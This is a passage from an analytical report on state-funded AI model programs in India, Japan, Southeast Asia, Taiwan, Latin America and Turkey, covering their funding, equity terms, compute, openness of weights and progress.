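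The nine million GPU hours reported to India's parliament are about what 1,060 chips deliver running non-stop for a year. South Korea has promised roughly that many chips to each of its two finalists for 2027. India's total is only about half of what Sarvam alone reportedly won in 2025, which was the use of 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million hours. Either the total leaves out some of the biggest allocations, or the builders have received much less chip time than the announcements implied.

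### What the state gets in return

IndiaAI first supports builders with grants or compute credits, released as they reach agreed milestones, and the government takes equity later. IndiaAI told applicants this in its call for proposals. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* quotes a clause that lets builders combine the state's money with funds they raise elsewhere.

The government also wanted the right to use the models. Abhishek Singh, the official then in charge of the mission, said in early 2025 that builders would earn money from their models but the government would keep full autonomy to use them for the public good, as Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* reported. Such a right does not require anyone to publish the weights. Open release became a firm expectation only some months later, after an argument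 about Sarvam.

### Sarvam: from a French base to a trillion parameters

On 26 April 2025, the mission selected Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, to develop an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. According to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*, the model is meant to improve governance and access to public services.

Sarvam soon had to defend Sarvam-M, its 24-billion-parameter model of that spring, which was adapted from Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Critics asked why the firm chosen to build India's sovereign model was improving a French one. Sarvam-M would have been ineligible under the rule that removed Naver Cloud from the Korean contest. But the mission was paying for a different model, so the criticism was about whether Sarvam could train a large model from scratch.

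The other complaint was about openness. Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded startups were publishing their models while Sarvam, with a public subsidy, was not. Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's founders, answered that the state was getting equity for its compute. That is a fair answer to the charge of a giveaway, but not to the case for openness, since a shareholder gains nothing when competitors can download the product. Sarvam still gave way. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* reported that co-founder Vivek Raghavan promised to release the models Sarvam was building under the mission, and that Singh confirmed that government-sponsored language models in general would be released.

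Sources give two figures for the state's support. Outlook Business reported Rs 98.68 crore in 2025 for the 4,096 H100s, and the Press Information Bureau reported Rs 246.72 crore (about $28 million) in February 2026 for financial and compute support together. The two figures very probably describe the same chips, because the first is almost exactly 40 percent of the second, and renting 4,096 H100s for six months at the listed price of Rs 139 an hour would cost about Rs 249 crore. The larger figure looks like the full rental bill, and the smaller like the 40 percent share that the state had first offered to pay.

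Sarvam showed two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and released their weights in March. The original plan was for the larger model to have 120 billion parameters. The release settled the doubt, raised by Sarvam-M, about whether the company could train models from scratch. Measurements of the models' quality appear later in this report.

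By then Sarvam also had business with several governments. The Press Information Bureau lists a planned 50-megawatt computing hub with the state of Odisha and a research park in Tamil Nadu with a 20-megawatt data centre, as well as its work for the national identity authority.

Private investors followed in June 2026 with $234 million, the first part of a planned $300 million round, at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. The IT company HCLTech led with $150 million, more than five times the state's contribution.

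The state was also due to become a shareholder in that round. In exchange for the subsidised chips, Sarvam had issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, citing The Economic Times, reported that they would convert during the round into a stake of 1 to 2 percent. The government has not published the terms, but the range is plausible. At the new valuation, the debentures would convert into about 1.9 percent of the company if they cover the full Rs 246.72 crore, or about 1.1 percent if they cover only the 60 percent left after the original subsidy. In both cases the state would pay roughly the price that HCLTech paid, with no reward for taking the risk a year earlier. A stake that small would also give it little say over what Sarvam releases.

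### Whether the trillion-parameter model will be open

Sarvam announced a model of more than a trillion parameters at its first developer conference, at the end of July. Kumar said the company was training it from scratch in India for coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and expected it within six months, or by about the end of January 2027. In November the company still planned to launch it "soon".

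Sarvam has made no public commitment to release this model's weights. Neither Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* nor Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports one. The 2025 promise covered the models Sarvam was building with the mission's support. The company has said the private money raised in June will help train its next frontier model. If private investors pay for most of the training, Sarvam can argue that the promise doesn't apply.

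An open release of Sarvam's largest model is possible but uncertain. Sarvam already charges $0.80 per million tokens for access to its 105-billion-parameter model, even though the weights are public. It has also started renting out computing time for other companies' models, a business that doesn't depend on keeping its own models closed. But a model built for cybersecurity raises the same worry as the Korean government's security model, and Sarvam's new investors, like those in Korea's frontier program, may prefer to keep it closed.

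### BharatGen and the makers of smaller models

The mission's largest grant, Rs 988.6 crore (about $114 million), is going to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. It is for a model that handles text, speech and images and may grow to a trillion parameters. The grant is four times Sarvam's support and nearly a tenth of the mission's budget, so the money is more concentrated than a list of 20 proposals suggests.

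BharatGen began in 2024, before the call for proposals. Free Press Journal's *BharatGen AI To Complete Text Models In 22 Indian Languages This Month* reported that it already had speech and vision models in 15 languages when the science minister, Jitendra Singh, told parliament that text models for all 22 official languages were nearly ready. BharatGen gives the program a builder that doesn't need sales to survive. A startup under pressure to earn money will tend to serve Hindi and English speakers first, whereas a public consortium can give smaller languages the same attention. The risk is that it also lacks pressure from customers to make its models useful, and the size of its allocation so far mainly reflects the government's hopes.

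Gnani works on speech and won its place with a plan for a 14-billion-parameter voice model. Vaishnaw listed its speech-to-speech model among the notable ones in his July reply. Raghavan says that voice has to come first in India and that nearly 57 percent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Hundreds of millions of Indians still carry basic phones, on which a typed chat window is of little use.

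ZenteiQ chose to build small models. Its two Dhīr models, which the mission released in November 2026, have 2 billion and 5 billion parameters and can run on a mobile phone without a connection. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) lists the intended users as defence, government, industry and schools, particularly in places with poor connectivity or sensitive data. These models may offer the most complete protection against a foreign cut-off, since the user needs neither a foreign model nor anyone's server. However, models of this size can search and summarise a ministry's documents but can't do the work people wanted Mythos for.

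Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched a language model and a speech generator, together called Chariot-1, on 26 November. Indian languages use many scripts, and a model normally has to learn each one separately. Chariot's main contribution may be IndicShift, an open-source technique that maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, so that what the model learns in one language carries over to related languages. The company reports a gain of 5 to 8 percent on Indian languages for the same amount of compute, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). If other teams reproduce that gain, the benefit will reach well beyond Chariot's own users. The ministry calls Chariot one of the first four teams it selected, but the 2025 lists name Gan AI instead, so Chariot may be the same venture under a new name.

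### Soket: a seed round paid mostly in chips

Soket is the clearest example of the mission helping a company that nobody else would fund. The Bengaluru team of about 20 people spent two years seeking venture capital to build a foundation model, but most investors preferred application companies and doubted that an Indian model could succeed. The mission gave Soket access to 1,536 H100s. In November 2026, Soket announced EKA-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, and it released the weights on 1 December.

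On the same day, Soket announced $27 million in seed funding in a round led by the IndiaAI Mission (Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026)). About $21 million of this came as computing and storage rather than cash, and $6 million came from private investors, according to *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The article doesn't give a source for the split, but other reports are consistent with it. Two of the private investors, Bajaj Finance and the banking-software company Pennant Technologies, invested $4 million between them. Pennant wants to use the work in its products for banks (Business Standard's *Pennant Technologies Invests USD 2 Million in Soket AI* (2026)). Soket has no paying customers yet.

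Soket plans a 120-billion-parameter model in the first quarter of 2027 and an attempt at a trillion parameters in the second half of the year, and it is talking to investors about more than $200 million. These plans warrant a little scepticism, because the mission chose Soket in May 2025 based on its plan for a 120-billion-parameter model, and eighteen months later the company had published one less than a quarter of that size. However, it did so with a tiny team and very little cash, and with EKA-1, new investors now have something to test.

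### Many grants or one contest

India and South Korea differ more in how builders keep their support than in the size of the first grants. Korean teams had to outperform each other to keep their chips, while Indian builders receive their support by meeting milestones, and the government keeps adding new builders. Korea's five original teams shared about $150 million, an average of $30 million each. In India, Sarvam's support was worth about $28 million and Soket's $21 million, though BharatGen's was far higher.

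India's method protects against bad judging, because an official who misjudges one builder still has nineteen others. In South Korea, the ministry removed Motif, the team with the best score on the international index, largely because users gave it low scores. India's method also produces more variety, because a two-billion-parameter model for phones would have had no chance in a contest that measured every entry against the world's leading systems.

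The drawback is that nobody outside the ministry can easily tell which builders are doing well. Korea's scoring was flawed, but Korea put the models through the same tests and published enough for outsiders to find the flaws. In India, a builder can meet all its milestones with a mediocre model. In practice, private investors now do much of the selecting. Sarvam has raised several times its public support from them, and Soket's plans depend on doing the same. Investors have a strong incentive to judge well, but they judge the prospect of profit, which is a poor guide to whether a model serves Santali speakers or would help India if foreign suppliers cut off access.

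### Are the sums too small?

Sarvam's June round was enormous by Indian standards, but Krishnadevan (2026), in *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round*, called it "a drop in the ocean" by the standards of the frontier. Public money falls short too. Bae's estimate for Mythos-class hardware in Korea, about $2.6 billion, is more than twice the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget, which also has to cover courses and laboratories. Some Indians want a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, which would change this, but it is only a proposal.

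Raghavan replies that the alternative is worse. In a speech in Bengaluru in November, he compared India's heavy use of ChatGPT to the colonial trade in which the country exported raw cotton and bought back the cloth. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, warning that India could end up as a digital colony. But keeping data in India doesn't require an Indian model. Sarvam's own new service, Token Factory, offers foreign models on GPUs located in India.

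A more practical defence is that India wants AI that is cheaper to use. The government says its strategy is to spread AI through farming, health, schools and courts, where price and language matter more than having a frontier model. Sarvam said in July that its 105-billion-parameter model cost less than a fifth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Low prices are an advantage if the model is good enough for the job, but they don't prove that Indian developers have found a cheap way to build strong models, because a company with subsidised chips and fresh capital can afford to charge little.

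The builders seem less and less satisfied with this defence. Sarvam wants to build a trillion-parameter model because, it says, small models cannot handle work such as coding and cybersecurity. BharatGen and Soket also plan models of that size. If bigger models are needed, the critics' point about money becomes harder to answer, and India would be dividing scarce chips among three attempts at a similar goal. Korean companies facing that problem told their government that they would rather pool their resources. India's mission could encourage pooling, since it supplies chips to all three builders and holds or expects shares in at least one of them, but its rules reward each builder for finishing its own model.

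## Japan: from many small grants to one national company

Japan started much as India did, by helping many developers with their computing costs. Its first program, GENIAC, has supported startups, large firms and research institutes since 2024. In June 2026 the industry ministry, METI, added a second program, FRONTia, which puts far more money into a single new company, Noetra. FRONTia is due to spend up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.1 billion) over five years on models that Noetra will build for robots and factories.

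### GENIAC: help for many builders

METI runs GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, with NEDO, a state agency that finances industrial research. They pick projects in rounds and run a community where developers share what they learn. One round in 2026 added 16 model projects.

GENIAC now concentrates on industrial uses. METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), the ministry's plan for evaluating FRONTia, assigns the general model to the new project and industry-specific models to GENIAC. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026) added nine projects to prepare factory and other data for AI, and two to build models for robots. The *成果発表カタログ* (2026) of GENIAC PRIZE, which rewards finished applications, lists top awards of 100 million yen for software that helps officials with work such as examining patents,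 and 70 million yen (about $430,000) for finding and reducing safety risks in generative AI.

Officials saw a weakness in Japan's many specialised models. According to *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, NEDO's basic plan for FRONTia, Japanese developers build these models on top of foreign ones, so foreign companies' business strategies could determine what Japanese AI can do and how much electricity it needs.

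### PLaMo, Sarashina, Namazu and Rakuten AI 3.0

Japanese companies with state support have trained models from scratch and adapted foreign ones. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, trained the PLaMo models, and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, trained Sarashina. *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (IDC, 2026) counts the leaders of these two efforts among the few people in Japan who can build a foundation model from scratch. A catalogue of Japanese models kept by the research community LLM-jp includes a 465-billion-parameter Sarashina model from 2024. SB Intuitions made it by expanding a trained 70-billion-parameter model into a mixture of experts, and published it under a licence that bars commercial use.

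Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, adapts existing models. On 25 November 2026 it announced Namazu Small, a 30-billion-parameter model built on the pre-trained version of Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Nano. Sakana did all the further training itself, and the model beats an Nvidia model four times its size on average test scores, according to 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026).

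With GENIAC support, the online retailer Rakuten developed Rakuten AI 3.0, a mixture-of-experts model with about 700 billion parameters, and released it in March 2026. The company said it had drawn on the open-source community but, unlike Sakana, did not name a base model. Users who opened the published configuration file found the architecture of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. This is strong evidence that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design but weaker evidence that it used DeepSeek's weights, since a developer can copy an architecture and train it from randomly initialized weights. Comparing the two models' weights would settle whether Rakuten started from DeepSeek's.

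If Rakuten did start from DeepSeek's weights, its model would have failed the technical test that removed Naver Cloud in South Korea. GENIAC let builders adapt foreign models, so the fair complaint against Rakuten is about disclosure. Disclosure has practical value for buyers because a DeepSeek model gave the answer about the Senkaku Islands that alarmed a Japanese politician, and any company adapting a DeepSeek model has to find and correct such answers itself.

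### LLM-jp: a model with its training data

By contrast, the LLM-jp community publishes the training data along with the weights of the models it trains from scratch. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute, leads the community, which has more than 2,700 participants by NII's count.

The community's earlier LLM-jp-3 family ran from 150 million to 172 billion parameters, and its largest model was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. All eight sizes were trained on the same datasets, according to *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3* from LLMC, NII's language-model centre. For LLM-jp-4, released from April 2026, NII chose smaller models and much more text. It assembled a corpus of 19.5 trillion tokens, about six times the previous one, and trained the first two models on about 11.7 trillion of them, according to NII's *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*.

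The latest version, LLM-jp-4.1, came out on 28 September 2026 as three models: one with 8.6 billion parameters, one with 33 billion, and a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion in total and about 3.8 billion active. All three are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. NII redid the post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with about three times as much material as before. This stage took 67 hours on 128 Nvidia chips for the largest model. All three models can now call outside programs, a basic requirement for AI agents. *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the release in detail.

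NII used a foreign model to help train even this one. To teach its model which answers people prefer, NII had the model write four answers to each instruction and scored them with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It kept the best and worst answers as a pair only when their scores clearly differed, and discarded pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to prefer a certain length.

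NII accepts lower scores to publish data with a clear origin. Its 33-billion-parameter model did about as well on average as gpt-oss-120b but trailed newer models of its own size, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, especially in mathematics and science. In an internal experiment, adding training data published by other developers considerably raised its results on a hard mathematics test. NII left that data out for licensing reasons, because it contained the output of other companies' models. The release is almost fully open, but a licence stopped NII from redistributing one safety dataset.

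Its reports on failed experiments are useful too. The tuning data included text from other companies' models, so LLM-jp sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. NII filtered out such statements, and correct answers about the model's identity rose from 8 out of 24 to 23. But correct answers about other AI companies fell from 17 out of 18 to 9, and the model more often invented an answer when asked about something that doesn't exist, such as LLM-jp's chief executive. 春夏冬 reports that NII tried a gentler filter, which fixed these problems, but the model then identified itself correctly only 16 times out of 24. NII released the version with the first filter and published all the figures, which a company selling the model would have had little reason to do.

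### FRONTia: one project and one contractor

FRONTia grew out of the basic AI plan that Japan's cabinet adopted in December 2025 under the AI Promotion Act. According to NEDO's plan, the state should pay for a general model because the necessary chips cost more upfront than a single Japanese company is likely to risk, and because whether a market for the model exists could depend on how far foreign governments extend their trade controls. NEDO therefore commissions the work, whereas GENIAC subsidises companies' own projects.

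NEDO's call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), was open from 24 March to 22 April 2026 and required each bid to cover the whole project. A small team with a good idea for one component could therefore take part only by joining a larger group. On 30 June, METI announced that it would fund a joint proposal from Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute.

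The project's budget for the first fiscal year is 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion), twice the five-year budget of India's whole mission. The rest of the trillion-yen maximum is less certain, because the first contract runs only to March 2028 and, under the call, the government can cut the budget or stop the work after a review or a change of policy.

The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* reported that the money comes from Japan's green transition bonds. This is why applicants had to contribute to reducing the country's carbon dioxide emissions. METI hopes that AI in industry, transport and buildings will help cut emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035.

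### Noetra's owners and staff

Noetra has 44 investors, led by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda. The list it published in July includes robot makers such as Fanuc and Yaskawa, steelmakers, builders, Japan's three largest banks and several AI developers with their own models, including Preferred Networks, Sakana AI and Rakuten. These companies own shares in the winner, Noetra, whereas such companies in South Korea competed for the state's chips.

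Noetra's staff come largely from the same companies, with engineers from SoftBank, Preferred Networks and other investors working there on secondment. Its president, Hironobu Tanba, built language models at SoftBank, and the head of Preferred Networks leads the joint research. Noetra planned for the development track, which builds the models, to have about 100 engineers and researchers in its first year, according to a workshop report by GENIAC (2026). It wants to train many of them before assigning them to teams for language models, multimodal models and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change.

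AIST runs the exploratory track, which investigates methods that Noetra might adopt later. The track has five research areas, from efficient learning to robotics, and two of them have directors from Carnegie Mellon University. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports 13 partner institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge. METI wants the joint research to produce 30 papers at leading conferences in fiscal 2026 and 60 in fiscal 2028.

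Having 44 owners could cause problems for Noetra. IDC points out that the project needs its investors' factory data, but each investor treats its data as a trade secret and would have to put it into the same system as its competitors' data. Companies that share data may demand in return that Noetra tune the model to their own products, and trying to satisfy every owner could produce a model that suits none of them.

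### Why robots

Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI on general-purpose models, Asia Times reported. *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (快科技, 2026), citing Nikkei, attributes this choice to American and Chinese spending on the most advanced models, in fields such as cyber defence, which makes it ever harder for Japan to catch up. Japan is better placed in manufacturing because it has a large robot industry and decades of factory records, many of which foreign developers can't collect from the internet. METI wants Japanese companies to hold more than 30 percent of the world market for AI robots in 2040, and also talks of putting 10 million of these robots to work in Japan by then.

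Noetra still has to build a good language model first, because a robot that takes spoken instructions needs to understand them and plan its steps. METI's first target for the project is a model that roughly matches the basic performance of the open models Japanese companies already use. This is much easier to reach than the Korean ministry's initial target of 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. But a Japanese company that already has an equally good free model will need another reason to switch, such as better Japanese or a guarantee of continued supply.

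FRONTia's focus on robots also means it doesn't directly address the fear that Mythos raised. If the United States again cut off foreign users' access to its best models for finding software flaws, a Japanese model built for factories would be limited help to a bank's security team.

### When the first model is due

Noetra's first model is due by the end of March 2027. The company's statement says the reasoning model will arrive in phases from "the fiscal year ending March 31, 2027 (fiscal 2026)". METI's evaluation plan also calls for at least one model in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. The Next Web put the first model in fiscal 2027 and more than a year away. The confusion probably arose because Japan names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it begins.

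By fiscal 2028, Noetra plans to have a model that handles text, images, video and sound together. NEDO's deadline for that model is March 2029. By fiscal 2030, Noetra hopes to have what it calls "Real-world Native AI", a model that understands space and the physical properties of objects.

The company will at first use computing power from Japanese providers. The roughly 27,500 Nvidia processors will go into its own data centre in Sakai, near Osaka, where construction should start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. IDC says the theoretical performance will be at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, Japan's leading AI computing platform. On this schedule, Noetra will have only about nine months on the new machines before the March 2029 deadline. If construction is delayed by a year, it will have to meet that deadline using rented capacity.

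### Yearly reviews without a rival

A committee of outside experts will review the project every year. It will look at how well the models whose weights Noetra has provided perform and at developments elsewhere, and decide whether the project should continue, possibly with new targets. METI plans to split each review into two meetings, one before the ministry requests the next year's budget and one before it pays the money out, with shorter check-ins in between.

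That is formally stricter than India's system of milestones, but the committee has no second Japanese team to compare Noetra with. When the Korean ministry eliminated Motif, it still had three other builders. If Noetra's models disappoint, METI can revise the plan, lower the target or abandon several years of work, and the 44 shareholders will have good reasons to oppose the last option. METI also had not yet set the performance targets when it published its plan in April. The reviewers can use public benchmarks to compare Noetra's models with foreign ones and see how far behind Japan is, but they can't learn from this whether a different Japanese team would have done better.

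METI's main target for 2030 is also flawed. The goal is for at least 80 percent of the companies working to put physical AI into practice to use Noetra's models, but METI will count only companies that receive a certain amount of government support. Those companies have an obvious reason to choose the government's model, so the figure could be high even if nobody else in Japan wanted the model.

### What "widely available" means

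Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reported that METI wants to make the model widely available to Japanese companies. Under NEDO's plan, the project will provide trained weights widely to Japanese companies that develop or use models, which would give them more than paid access over the internet.

The published plans do not promise an open-weight release. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a summary of the winning proposal, says that Noetra will publish the weights "within Japan" (国内に公開) while the project is running, and will manage the release. The report in 快科技 adds that distribution will follow the revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which Japan uses to control exports of sensitive technology. Noetra's July statement mentions only a staged external release. According to Verdict, Nvidia has said that the technology in the data centre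 will enable "open multimodal foundation models", but Nvidia supplies the chips and does not decide who gets the weights.

That decision seems to rest largely with the state. *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026), NEDO's contract terms for the development track, requires Noetra to transfer its patents and its copyrights in programs and databases to NEDO free of charge, and to apply for permission to use them. NEDO's reason, given in the call, is that the model should serve as infrastructure for many companies, with no single company controlling it. These terms give the Japanese state a far stronger position than India gets from its stake of 1 or 2 percent in Sarvam. However, one clause lets whoever made an invention ask for an exclusive licence, normally for up to five years. NEDO can refuse, and would probably have to for anything other companies need to run the model.

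It is unclear how NEDO would keep the weights inside Japan. It could require companies to register and sign an agreement before downloading them, which would at least create a list of who has them. But the weights would still be easy to copy, and the more companies hold them, the more likely it is that one leaks them or has them stolen. Limiting powerful AI would be harder under Noetra's plan than with a closed Korean model, because many organisations would hold the weights, but easier than with LLM-jp, because a government would know which organisations had them and could bind those organisations by law.

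### Dependence on Nvidia

Critics object that a project meant to free Japan from foreign AI will run on a single American company's chips. IDC agrees that it will, but considers the criticism beside the point. It thinks Japan has given up sovereignty over computing and is trying to keep ownership of the factory data and the models built from it, which leaves the country between independence and subordination. IDC thinks the project's success depends more on whether Noetra can produce something usable.

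The reply is reasonable after June 2028, because a government that stops exporting chips can't remove those already running in Sakai. Noetra could go on training for years, although it would struggle to expand or replace broken parts. The reply is much weaker before then, because construction hasn't begun and an American export ban in 2027 could leave Japan with a building but no processors. NEDO's plan cites the reach of foreign trade controls as a reason to build a domestic model, but those same controls could stop the project.

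Nvidia is also a competitor. It publishes open models for robots, including Cosmos and Isaac GR00T. IDC reports that Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed to building on them in the week of Noetra's launch. All three are Noetra shareholders. By the time Noetra has a model that understands physical space, around 2030, they will have had several years to design their products around Nvidia's software. Noetra will then have to offer them something good enough to justify switching.

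## Smaller and shared programs: Southeast Asia, Taiwan, Latin America, Canada and Turkey

Most governments spend far less on AI models than South Korea, India or Japan, and many pay for none. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. By June 2026 the index covered 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Four in ten of those countries back a single project, and 80 percent of the projects added in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres.

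Governments that do want a model more often adapt an existing one than train their own from scratch. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts roughly 63 model projects, of which 21, or a third, trained a model from scratch. CNAS elsewhere puts the share at about 40 percent, perhaps because it leaves out projects that don't disclose their method. In a separate index by the research firm Counterpoint, 56 percent of national models are adaptations, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. CNAS also finds that the number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year.

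### Builders and distributors

Some states have engineers who can train a large model from scratch, while others adapt foreign open-weight models and distribute the altered versions. The difference matters if governments ever try to limit powerful AI. If American and Chinese developers stopped publishing stronger weights, states that can train their own models could still develop more capable ones. States that rely on adaptation probably could not make much further progress, because a modest amount of further training on local text teaches a model new vocabulary and facts without making it much more capable overall.

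Distributors also create some risk. Further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and a model that writes fluent Javanese is also more useful for defrauding Javanese speakers. But anyone can already download the original model, so a distributor adds little to the existing danger.

South Korea's ministry made much the same distinction when it required contestants to start from random weights. The distinction can blur in practice, because a developer with enough chips could use more computing power on further training than went into the base model. Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, blurs it in another way. According to CNAS, the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support, and AlemLLM is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese model. If so, Kazakhstan depends on a particular supplier for its next model, whereas a country that adapts open weights can choose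 among several.

### Singapore, Taiwan and Indonesia

Singapore has the money and technical skill to train a sizeable model, but it concentrates on adapting existing ones. AI Singapore, a government-funded national research program, publishes the open-weight SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. In July 2026, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) reported that SEA-LION had switched its base model from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen.

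The swap illustrates the best argument for adapting an existing model. AI Singapore can move to a stronger base whenever one appears and keep its own regional data and tests, while a country that has spent its budget training its own model is stuck with the result for a year or more. Singapore still depends on foreign developers. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on proprietary ones, but warns that it may still leave a country dependent.

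The supply of good base models may also shrink. Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 projects that disclose one to CNAS. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) notes that Meta's AI chief called the company's newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. Chavez, who co-wrote the CNAS index, adds that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach to Qwen.

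That would be a bigger problem for Taiwan than for Singapore. Taiwan's government funds TAIDE, a family of open-weight models for Taiwanese users, which its developers built on Llama. One purpose of TAIDE is to give Taiwan an alternative to models from mainland China, so the government could hardly switch to Qwen, as Singapore did. It would have to find another American or European base model, or train its own. Taiwan has more to work with than most places with small programs. CNAS lists it among the few with working projects in computing, models and data, and recorded a new Taiwanese model for the financial sector in the first half of 2026.

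Indonesia relies more on business. Its Sahabat-AI project also used Llama, according to Chavez. GoTo, the ride-hailing and payments group that helped start the project, put its Indonesian-language model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in October 2026. Yeo (2026) reported in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* that the model covers Bahasa Indonesia and four regional languages and is free even for commercial use. GoTo has a use for such a model because it serves customers in those languages.

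Open release is the norm for national models. Chavez found that 37 of the 50 language-model projects in the index in January 2026 had published weights and another six had promised to. Three were clearly closed, including Brazil's SoberanIA at its launch and an administrative pilot by Vietnam's Viettel.

### Latam-GPT: sharing a model among countries

Latam-GPT is the clearest attempt to share the work among several states. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads it, with more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. The first version had about $550,000 in funding and CENIA trained it on Amazon's cloud, according to Particle.news' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America*. Canada's planned investment in Cohere, described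 below, is about 2,000 times that amount.

The team considered training a model from scratch. *LatamGPT* (Florez, 2026), a set of slides from a team member, estimates that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text would take 39 days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The training requires 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion operations, or about 8.4 × 10^23. The estimate looks too optimistic, because each chip would have to run the whole time at roughly the highest speed Nvidia advertises. Real training runs tend to achieve between a fifth and two fifths of that speed, so three to six months would be more realistic.

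CENIA instead continued training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 297 billion tokens covering 20 Latin American countries, then tuned it to follow instructions. *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), a page from a hosting company, describes both stages and gives a release date of 29 May 2026. By the same formula, the continued training took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, a seventh of the number planned for training from scratch.

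That was a sensible choice because Meta had already trained the base model on about 15 trillion tokens. With a seventh of the computing power needed to train from scratch, CENIA got a model trained on more than seven times as much text. Latam-GPT belongs with the distributors because the Latin American training added only about 2 percent to the computation Meta had put into the model. Even the from-scratch version would have used less than a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that Schwab and colleagues use as the threshold for a frontier developer.

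The weights are public. By July, the project's Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, showed a download count of 891, which is modest for a model meant to serve a continent. The model needs about 140 gigabytes of chip memory in the usual 16-bit format, so many of the universities and small firms it was meant for will have to use it through a hosting company.

CENIA's partners contributed text and expertise. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* described a collection of more than 8 terabytes of text from over 30 institutions, gathered when CENIA still planned a model of about 50 billion parameters. The partners have contributed much less computing power because they have so little of it. Brazil holds 92 percent of the region's processing capacity, and only Brazil and Colombia have budgets to carry out their national AI strategies, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia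 artificial en América Latina* (2026). CENIA plans further training on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá that costs around $5 million. This should reduce its reliance on Amazon, but that sum is too small to train a frontier model.

Chile's government doesn't treat Latam-GPT as a replacement for American AI. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with the Chilean science ministry to bring AI into public administration, train civil servants and help startups.

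### EVREN: a state that hosts models

EVREN, which Turkish headlines call a national AI platform, is a place to prepare data and to train and run models rather than a national model itself. The Presidency of Defence Industries, the state agency that buys and develops weapons, created it. Hacı Bayram Veli University (2026) told its staff about the platform in June, and the agency opened it to a wider public in September. EVREN runs 11 open-weight language models on computers in Turkey, so a defence company can use one without sending its data abroad. Haberler's *Milli yapay zeka platformu EVREN* (2026) reported that the platform had 64 H200 chips and about 15,000 active users.

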